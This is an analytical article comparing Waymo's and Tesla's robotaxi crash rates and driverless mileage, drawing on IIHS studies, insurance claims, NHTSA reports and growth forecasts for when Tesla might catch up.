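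Waymo's best-known figure comes from the first row. In June 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had 94% fewer crashes "causing serious or fatal injuries". The figure on its safety page is now 95%, which had appeared by September in the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Smart Cities Dive wrongly applied the 94% to all injury crashes, for which the reduction is 82%.

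Waymo counts an injury as serious if the police report marks it as incapacitating or fatal. The 95% reduction implies about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from 85% to 99%. Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, so a serious crash could be missing from the figure for a while.

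Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re have also compared insurance claims, which avoids the problem of crashes not reported to the police. In 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's cars can't explain much of the difference. But these are liability claims, which depend on who was at fault, so they measure something different from the crash rates on Waymo's page.

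### The insurance institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison made for IIHS, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as an independent nonprofit. Car insurers fund the institute and have an interest in knowing which cars crash. But the researchers relied on Waymo to supply its own mileage, and Waymo's safety page lists the institute's chief research officer among the company's research partners.

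The study started with the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others sent NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. It excluded hundreds of duplicates, then crashes off public roads, crashes with the automation switched off and incidents that weren't crashes. It classified each of the remaining 736 crashes as reportable if, based on the description, a reasonable person would have told the police. An airbag deployment counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. Only 22% of the crashes qualified, including 89 Waymo crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation.

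IIHS found that these 64 crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles, amounted to a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower and that of single-vehicle crashes 85% lower. Teoh and colleagues also report that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

The overall result differed by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. IIHS notes that the Austin sample was small. Waymo began limited driverless service there only in 2024, the last year of the study. If a fleet drives a million miles in a city where human drivers would have four crashes over that distance, one crash more or fewer changes the result by 25 percentage points. Waymo later reported 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin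 over 21 million miles. The earlier Austin result is therefore weak evidence that Waymo drove worse there, but it shows how unreliable a small sample from a new city, such as Tesla's, can be.

San Francisco is more puzzling, because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests the 35% may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If San Francisco police record few crashes without injuries, the human rate for all crashes is too low, and Waymo's advantage looks smaller than it is.

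The researchers had to judge which Waymo crashes were reportable, and that judgment could bias the result either way. They counted every crash that a reasonable person would report, but real people often don't report theirs, so the actual reduction may be larger than 68%. It may also be smaller, because the companies write the crash descriptions and may leave things out. Jang used a language model to classify similar reports by a similar rule. The model classified 47% of the crashes whose reports named a police agency as unreportable, almost always because the description didn't mention the police. If IIHS missed as many reportable Waymo crashes as it found, the reduction would still be 36%.

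### Objections to the Waymo figures

DSHR's Blog collects the main criticisms, many of them from a January 2026 article by David Zipper. Henry Liu, a professor who has studied self-driving technology, told Zipper that Waymo controls what it publishes and that researchers don't have the raw data. Waymo offers downloads that identify each crash by its federal report number and list the miles driven in small map areas, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. IIHS has since done its own analysis, but like everyone else it had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

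Liu also called it unfair to compare cars on slow city streets with people who drive everywhere. This is a good objection to a national average, but Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways and is weighted toward the areas where its cars drive.

Empty cars are harder to account for. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University points out that a robotaxi often has nobody inside who could get hurt. Jang found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving automated cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The automated share rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap with human drivers.

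Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Its stronger argument is that airbag crashes fell by 82%, just like injury crashes, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. A comment under *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) cites a study by Awad Abdelhalim of MIT, who found that about 44% of Waymo's miles were driven empty. By a rough calculation, even if every injury had happened during the other 56%, the rate on those miles would be 1.2 injury crashes per million, still 68% below the human benchmark.

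Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, considers deaths the most accurate measure. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles. Americans drive around 80 million miles per death, so human drivers would average 1.6 deaths over the distance Waymo drove. Two fatal crashes is therefore unremarkable, and Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman estimates that it would need about 2 billion miles.

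DSHR's Blog argues that robotaxis should be compared with professional drivers because those are the drivers they would replace. It cites a 2006 newspaper report that New York's taxi and livery drivers crashed a third less often than other drivers. A Hunter College report in July 2026 put the city's for-hire drivers at about 14 times safer than its average driver, but the college withdrew that analysis three days later because of discrepancies in the data. Waymo says there are no public data on taxi crashes and mileage that would allow a proper comparison. If professional drivers are a third safer, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 73% compared with them. The blog calls it "not credible" that robotaxis are safer than professional drivers, but the evidence it cites that hasn't been withdrawn doesn't support that for Waymo.

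### Tesla's million miles

Eighteen crashes in a million miles happens to be the same rate as nine in 500,000. The range of 3.6 to 9 times the human rate would therefore also apply to the first million unsupervised miles, with the same errors in its benchmarks. The table shows how much the choice of benchmark changes the comparison.

| Human benchmark | Human rate per million miles | Tesla's comparable crashes | Tesla / human | Source of human rate |
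|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes, US | 1.9 | 18 | 9.5 | Waymo |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes, US | 3.3 | 18 | 5.5 | Waymo |
| The same, doubled for unreported crashes | 6.6 | 18 | 2.7 | Waymo, IIHS |
| Police-reported crash involvements, four Waymo cities | about 4 | about 4 | 1 | IIHS |
| Injury crashes, Austin | 3.25 | 0 or 1 | 0 to 0.3 | Waymo |

The third row corrects for unreported crashes, but it still uses a national average for a city taxi.

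The fourth row assumes that 22% of Tesla's crashes were police-reportable, the share IIHS found for other automated cars. That share is probably too low for Tesla. Until June 2025, companies also had to report trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. All of Tesla's Robotaxi crashes fall under the newer rules, so a larger share should be serious enough for a police report. If half were, Tesla's rate would be a little over twice the human rate. However, many of the collisions with published details happened at walking pace or slower, which suggests a lower share.

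*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives a rate of 15.5 crashes per million miles for human Uber drivers in San Francisco, slightly below Tesla's 18. But San Francisco's streets are difficult to drive, and the California reports behind that figure may include a different mix of minor crashes.

None of these comparisons shows that Tesla's cars crashed less often than human drivers when minor crashes are included. The most plausible results range from about the same crash rate as human drivers to nearly three times that rate. They give little support to Elluswamy's presentation of the million-mile figure as a testament to safety.

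The injury record looks better. Tesla's Robotaxis had at most one injury crash, while human drivers in Austin would have had about three over the same distance. The strength of this comparison depends on where Tesla drove the miles. If its other cities differ from Austin as much as Phoenix and San Francisco differ from each other, the human figure could be anywhere from about two to nearly seven.

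Tesla's figures up to 18 October are more informative. Its safety report, as summarized by DoNews, lists no airbag deployments in 3.1 million miles and estimates that human drivers would have had four. Waymo's Austin rate would put the human figure at about seven, so Tesla's benchmark isn't especially flattering to Tesla. Even if the human figure is four, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 2% chance of no deployments. This is the best evidence in Tesla's favor, because empty seats can't explain the absence of airbag deployments.

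According to the report, the cars also hit no pedestrians or cyclists. This is weaker evidence, because at the rates on Waymo's page, human drivers would have had only about two injury crashes with pedestrians or cyclists over that distance. Crashes with serious injuries are rarer still, at 0.17 per million miles for human drivers in Austin.

### What Tesla would have to publish

For a comparison as careful as Waymo's, researchers would need the following from Tesla:

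- unsupervised miles by city and month, with test drives listed separately
- miles by road type, so that freeway driving doesn't dilute the crash rate on city streets
- miles by neighborhood and by hour, because Tesla's service has mostly avoided the small hours, when crashes are more frequent
- a list of the crashes on those miles, with federal report numbers, locations and who or what was driving
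- the injuries in each crash on the scale police use, and whether an airbag deployed in any of the vehicles
- how many of the miles, and which of the crashes, involved an empty car

Tesla should have most of this already. In October it gave a weekly mileage for Austin alone, as Lambert reported, and it needs the other details to run the service. The injury scale might take more work, because Waymo has to request police reports to apply it. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for Cruise or Zoox, because only Waymo published its mileage.

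Jang partly gets around the missing mileage by comparing the kinds of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, rather than how often they crash. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, while human-driven cars were struck and did the striking equally often. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers.

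Jang's comparison with human drivers ends in 2024, before Tesla's service began, and nearly all the driverless crashes in it came from Waymo and Cruise. At least three of Tesla's first 18 driverless crashes involved only a Tesla and an object: the tree stump, the metal chain and the dumpster. All three were minor, and humans were driving remotely in two of them, so it is too early to say that Tesla's software is worse than Waymo's at avoiding such crashes. With a few dozen more crash reports, researchers could test whether it is, without knowing how far Tesla's cars had driven.

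## Compare the figure with Waymo's 200 million miles

On 4 September, the day after the Cybercab launch, TechRadar was "not convinced" that Tesla would catch up with Waymo, though it said Tesla's cars could "in theory". Waymo had passed 200 million rider-only miles and had just opened in three more cities, while Tesla's driverless service still focused on Austin and faced regulatory obstacles in San Francisco. In Tesla's favour, it was adding miles much faster than a few weeks earlier, and it builds the Cybercab itself, while Waymo fits its system to cars from manufacturers such as Zeekr.

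TechRadar's own figures don't support the theoretical case for Tesla catching up. At 148,000 miles a week, Tesla would need about 26 years to drive another 199 million miles, even if Waymo stopped driving. Tesla can catch up only if its weekly mileage keeps growing. The 200 million figure was also about six months old, and Waymo had since driven roughly 110 million more miles.

### Rider-only and unsupervised miles

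On its safety page, Waymo defines rider-only miles as "miles that Waymo has driven without a human driver" in the cities where it offers rides. TechRadar paraphrases this as "autonomous miles" driven in those cities, which omits the most important condition, that the car has no human driver. A car with a test driver at the wheel can also drive autonomously. TechRadar partly makes up for the omission by adding that the total excludes human-supervised testing.

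The article is more misleading about passengers. Waymo's total includes trips to the depot and between customers, but a reader could easily assume that it was all paid rides, because the article questions whether Tesla's million miles were. California publishes figures on these empty miles, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9% of Waymo's 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter had no rider on board. Some riders aren't customers either, because Waymo starts "rider-only operations" in a new city with its own employees as passengers.

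The two companies' miles are therefore mostly alike. In both cases the car drives with no employee on board to supervise it, with or without a passenger. The clearest difference is what remote staff do. Waymo says its remote staff only advise the software. According to Hubbard, they did so 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. Tesla's employees sometimes drive the car remotely, and Waymo's definition of rider-only miles would exclude those stretches.

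Waymo also runs its service around the clock, so its miles include the hours after midnight, when Tesla's service has mostly not run. Waymo breaks its total down by city. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Its Austin total alone was 21 times the distance Tesla's whole unsupervised fleet had driven by September.

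### Waymo's total on 3 September

Waymo announced 200 million miles in a post on X on 23 February 2026, which Stocktwits' *Alphabet's Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone* reported the same day. Six months later, Waymo used the number again in the title of a blog post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Electrek took this for a new milestone and wrote on 3 September that Waymo had announced 200 million miles "last week". By then, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) had reported more than 220 million miles up to the end of March, which is compatible with the blog post only if "200+ million" is a rounded minimum.

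The quarterly totals confirm this. EVMagz gives 96 million miles up to June 2025, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covers the next quarter. Chowdhry's *Waymo* (2026) gives the year-end total.

| Up to the end of | Rider-only miles | Average per week since previous date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 million | | EVMagz |
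| September 2025 | 127 million | 2.4 million | CleanTechnica |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 3.3 million | Chowdhry |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 3.9 million | Waymo |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 3.9 million | Waymo |

By these figures, Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in late February 2026, which matches its post on X. The pace for early 2026 is slightly overstated because Waymo added Atlanta to the count that quarter, including miles it had driven there earlier.

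Waymo didn't publish the June total until after the Cybercab launch, so on 3 September the latest public figure was still 220.6 million miles, which was five months out of date. If Waymo kept up its second-quarter pace of 557,000 miles a day, it drove another 36 million miles between the end of June and 3 September, for a total of about 307 million. Hubbard reports that Waymo's California mileage rose 18% in the third quarter. If mileage in its other cities grew as fast, the total was about 314 million. The calculations below use 310 million.

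Even this is probably too low, because Waymo's safety page covers only five metropolitan areas. It omits Dallas and Houston, where Waymo carried nearly 150,000 and more than 100,000 riders respectively between February and August. The total may also leave out freeway miles, because it matches the mileage implied by Waymo's crash benchmark, which applies only to surface streets. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a reduction of 82%, so the benchmark must be about 1,024 crashes. At the benchmark rate of 3.77 crashes per million miles, that corresponds to almost exactly the published total of 271.3 million miles.

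观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026) reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the end of October that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles. That must be another rounded minimum, because Waymo's third-quarter driving in California alone would have brought the June total to more than 304 million by the end of September.

### The size of the gap

On 3 September, Waymo was about 309 million miles ahead of Tesla's unsupervised cars, not 199 million. It had driven about 310 times as far.

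At its second-quarter pace, Waymo drives a million miles in about 43 hours. In August, Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* described Tesla's 380,000 miles as the distance Waymo drives in a day, though at the second-quarter pace it takes Waymo about 16 hours.

Waymo announced its first million rider-only miles in February 2023, about three and a half years before Tesla announced its own. Waymo's paid service opened in 2018 with safety drivers at the wheel, and customers began riding without them in late 2019. From that point, Waymo took a little over three years to reach a million miles, while Tesla took a little over seven months from its first customer rides without a monitor.

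Kothari also concludes that Tesla's early growth has been faster, but uses the wrong Waymo figures. Kothari compares Tesla's ten million miles with Waymo's first ten million "autonomous" miles, which took ten years, and its next ten million, which took one. Waymo announced those totals in 2020, three years before it reached a million miles without a human driver. Waymo must therefore have driven nearly all of the 20 million miles with a test driver in the car, so the right comparison is Tesla's supervised driving.

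The ratio of 310 to 1 compares the total miles the two fleets had driven by September, and the gap in weekly mileage was much smaller. In the week before the launch, Tesla drove roughly 149,000 unsupervised miles and Waymo at least 3.9 million, a ratio of 26 to 1 or somewhat more. By late November, Waymo's weekly mileage had risen to 6 million, according to FutureSearch, an automated forecasting site. Tesla was driving about 1.6 million miles a week by 2 December, so the weekly ratio had fallen below 4 to 1.

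### When Tesla could catch up

Any forecast depends on how Tesla's weekly mileage changes. If it had stayed at 149,000 miles after 3 September, Tesla would have fallen another 3.75 million miles behind Waymo every week.

Tesla's weekly mileage rose from an average of 41,000 in the three weeks before the July call to about 149,000 at the end of August, or by roughly 15,000 miles each week. If it instead keeps rising by that amount each week, Tesla's total in millions of miles after t weeks would be 1 + 0.149t + 0.0075t². Waymo's would be 310 + 3.9t if it keeps driving at its second-quarter pace. The two totals would be equal after about 572 weeks, or 11 years.

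With compounding, the weekly mileage grows by the same percentage each week, which changes the answer completely.

| Tesla's weekly mileage after 3 September | Tesla overtakes Waymo |
|---|---|
| Stays at 149,000 | Never |
| Rises by 15,000 every week | After 11 years, in 2037 |
| Grows 10% a week | After 14 months, in November 2027 |
| Grows 17% a week | After 9 months, in June 2027 |

All four rows assume that Waymo stays at 3.9 million miles a week, but its weekly mileage has been growing. If it keeps growing at the rate implied by FutureSearch's figures, about 1.5% a week, the June 2027 date becomes only a week or two later. But in the 11-year forecast, Tesla would never catch up, because Waymo's weekly mileage has been rising by about 78,000 miles every week, five times as much as Tesla's was in the summer.

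Over the next three months, Tesla's mileage grew even faster than the rate in the last row. Tesla had announced 10 million miles by 2 December, while growth of 17% a week would have brought the total to about 7.5 million and the steady increase of 15,000 to about 4 million.

Repeating the calculation from that date shows how unstable these forecasts are. Waymo had by then driven roughly 375 million miles, and Tesla's weekly mileage had been rising by about 175,000 every week since mid-October. If it keeps rising by that amount and Waymo stays at 6 million a week, Tesla catches up in September 2028. Three months of new data have cut the steady-growth forecast from 11 years to less than two. If Tesla's growth instead continues at 18% a week, it catches up in May 2027. We should know which forecast is closer by the end of January, because at 18% growth Tesla's weekly mileage would pass 6 million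 before then.

Growth can't keep compounding at this rate, though, and may not do so for even nine months. To overtake Waymo in June 2027 on the September forecast, Tesla would have to be driving about 68 million miles a week. At 100 to 150 miles per car per day, that would take 65,000 to 97,000 cars, compared with just over 1,300 in early December.

Tesla would also need enough customers. Waymo gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Electrek's August article, which works out to nearly 8 miles of driving per ride, including empty trips. At the same ratio, 68 million miles would mean almost 9 million rides a week. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* puts the US total at over 3.6 billion ride-hailing trips a year, or 69 million a week, so Tesla would need about an eighth of the national market. It could drive more empty miles instead, but the total would then be a poor measure of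 the service.

Waymo may not keep growing smoothly either. According to FutureSearch, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. About a week later, it filed recalls covering 4,488 vehicles. Money could also become a constraint. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October, so it's unlikely to run out of money soon.

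### What a mileage lead is worth

More miles make a crash rate estimate more precise. The relative uncertainty in a crash count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so if two fleets have the same crash rate and one has driven 310 times as far, its estimate is about 18 times as precise. This is why Waymo can compare its serious-injury rate with that of human drivers and Tesla can't yet.

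A fleet that drives farther also meets a greater number of rare hazards. If a particular hazard comes up once every 10 million miles, Waymo's cars would have met it about 31 times by September. Tesla's unsupervised cars would have had a 10% chance of meeting it at least once. Waymo's engineers can find such a case in their recordings, reproduce it in simulation and test a fix. But the freeway suspension suggests that experience on city streets doesn't necessarily carry over to other roads.

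Neither advantage measures how safely the cars drive. A fleet can cover 300 million miles with a high crash rate if its owner is willing to pay for the damage and regulators let it continue. Waymo advises readers to look at crashes per mile, not totals. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars had 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, more than eight times as many as Tesla had reported for its driverless cars by the end of September. That is 6.0 collisions per million miles, including contacts too minor for a federal report. Tesla had about 18 reportable crashes in its first million miles and about 6 per million in September, before any late reports. The two companies are far closer in crashes per mile than 310 to 1.

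Mileage isn't a good measure of the size of the service either. Waymo's California mileage rose 18% in the third quarter, but its rides there fell 3%. Most of the extra miles were driven without passengers. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into new territory.

### The case for supervised miles

Tesla's supporters can object that the 310-to-1 ratio leaves out most of Tesla's experience. Tesla customers had driven more than six billion miles with FSD (Supervised) by October 2025. If those miles count, Tesla is ahead of Waymo by about 20 to 1.

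Miller says Tesla's engineers look for situations that the software handles badly, collect similar examples from customers' cars, train a new version on them and send it back to the fleet. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, argued in 2019 that a large and varied enough set of unusual situations would let a neural network drive with cameras alone. Waymo had about 10 million miles of data at the time and Tesla over a billion. Waymo's cars meet many unusual situations in about a dozen cities, but customers' Teslas also drive on mountain roads, in small towns and in snow.

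Tesla also expects to build its cars more cheaply. In 2019, according to Miller, a Waymo car may have carried over $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's system added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car. The price of lidar has probably fallen a lot since then, but Musk said in 2024 that the Cybercab would cost under $30,000, as Smart Cities Dive noted. If Tesla can build cars at that price, it can put more on the road for the same money and collect more data, which should improve the software.

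The third part of the argument is that Tesla can enter new cities faster because its cars don't need detailed maps. The evidence so far is mixed. Tesla went from one city with unsupervised rides to six between January and July 2026, while Waymo went from 11 cities in April to 14 at the beginning of September, so Tesla added cities somewhat faster. But Tesla opened in small areas with few cars, and in October Austin still seems to have accounted for nearly four-fifths of its driverless miles. Software that generalizes well should let Tesla grow in many places at once, but Electrek saw no clear evidence of this in August, and most of the growth since then has come from Austin, where Tesla started.

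### Waymo's "false summit"

Waymo published its "10 AI lessons" post on 26 August, eight days before Elluswamy announced the million miles. In it, Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top of the mountain until the climber reaches it. The post doesn't name Tesla, but Electrek matches several of the lessons to specific Tesla decisions.

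Thirumalai's central argument in the post is that human supervision hides problems, because people "might unconsciously smooth over" some situations. Suppose a car with FSD (Supervised) approaches a cyclist who is about to swerve around a parked van. An attentive driver notices and brakes early, so the recording shows an uneventful pass and nobody learns whether the software would have braked in time. Without a human in the car, the software has to handle the cyclist and the results of its own mistakes.

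Tesla's best answer is that drivers' interventions are useful data. Every time a customer takes over, the car records a situation that its software may have been about to get wrong, and Tesla has a huge number of these recordings from billions of miles of driving. Tesla can also run the software on a recording to see what the software would have done, but the recording can't show how the cyclist would have reacted. Waymo says in the same post that when engineers simply replay recorded data in simulation, the surrounding traffic doesn't react to what the car does.

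Waymo's history weakens the strongest version of its argument. It drove about 20 million miles, nearly all with people in the cars, before completing its first million without them, and in July it was testing its new Hyundai cars with a specialist on board. So Waymo also treats supervised driving as useful preparation. The dispute is about whether a company can create a safe driverless car by improving a product designed for an attentive driver.

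On design, Waymo says that cameras need help from lidar and radar, and that a single neural network turning images into steering commands is too hard to check. Its cars have a separate system that can reject a dangerous plan. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they didn't meet its safety bar at its scale. If cameras miss something in glare or fog, a billion more miles of the same camera footage may not help. Miller points to two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot failed to detect the side of a white truck against a bright sky. Karpathy answered that people drive with eyes and a brain, on roads built for human vision.

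Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favor the company with the longest record, and that Waymo's experience "doesn't settle the debate". Waymo hasn't published the comparisons behind its conclusion about end-to-end systems, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem is the method or Waymo's version of it.

Tesla has since shown that a company can put driverless taxis on the road this way, at least in some districts and at some hours. But Waymo claims that only a purpose-built system can do it safely, so the crash record is a better test than the mileage. If supervised miles were a good substitute for driverless ones, Tesla should have had a much better crash record than Waymo over its first million driverless miles, because it started with hundreds of times as many supervised miles.

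In its first million miles, Waymo had 20 contacts, nearly half of them without damage, and no injuries. Tesla had about 18 crashes serious enough to report under looser rules, and possibly one injury. The comparison is rough because the companies drove in different cities and remote employees were driving in three of Tesla's crashes. But it doesn't suggest that billions of supervised miles had made Tesla's cars safer than Waymo's were at the same stage. Those miles may have helped Tesla reach a million unsupervised miles in seven months, while Waymo took more than three years, but Tesla also started later, with much better AI methods and faster computers than Waymo had in 2019.
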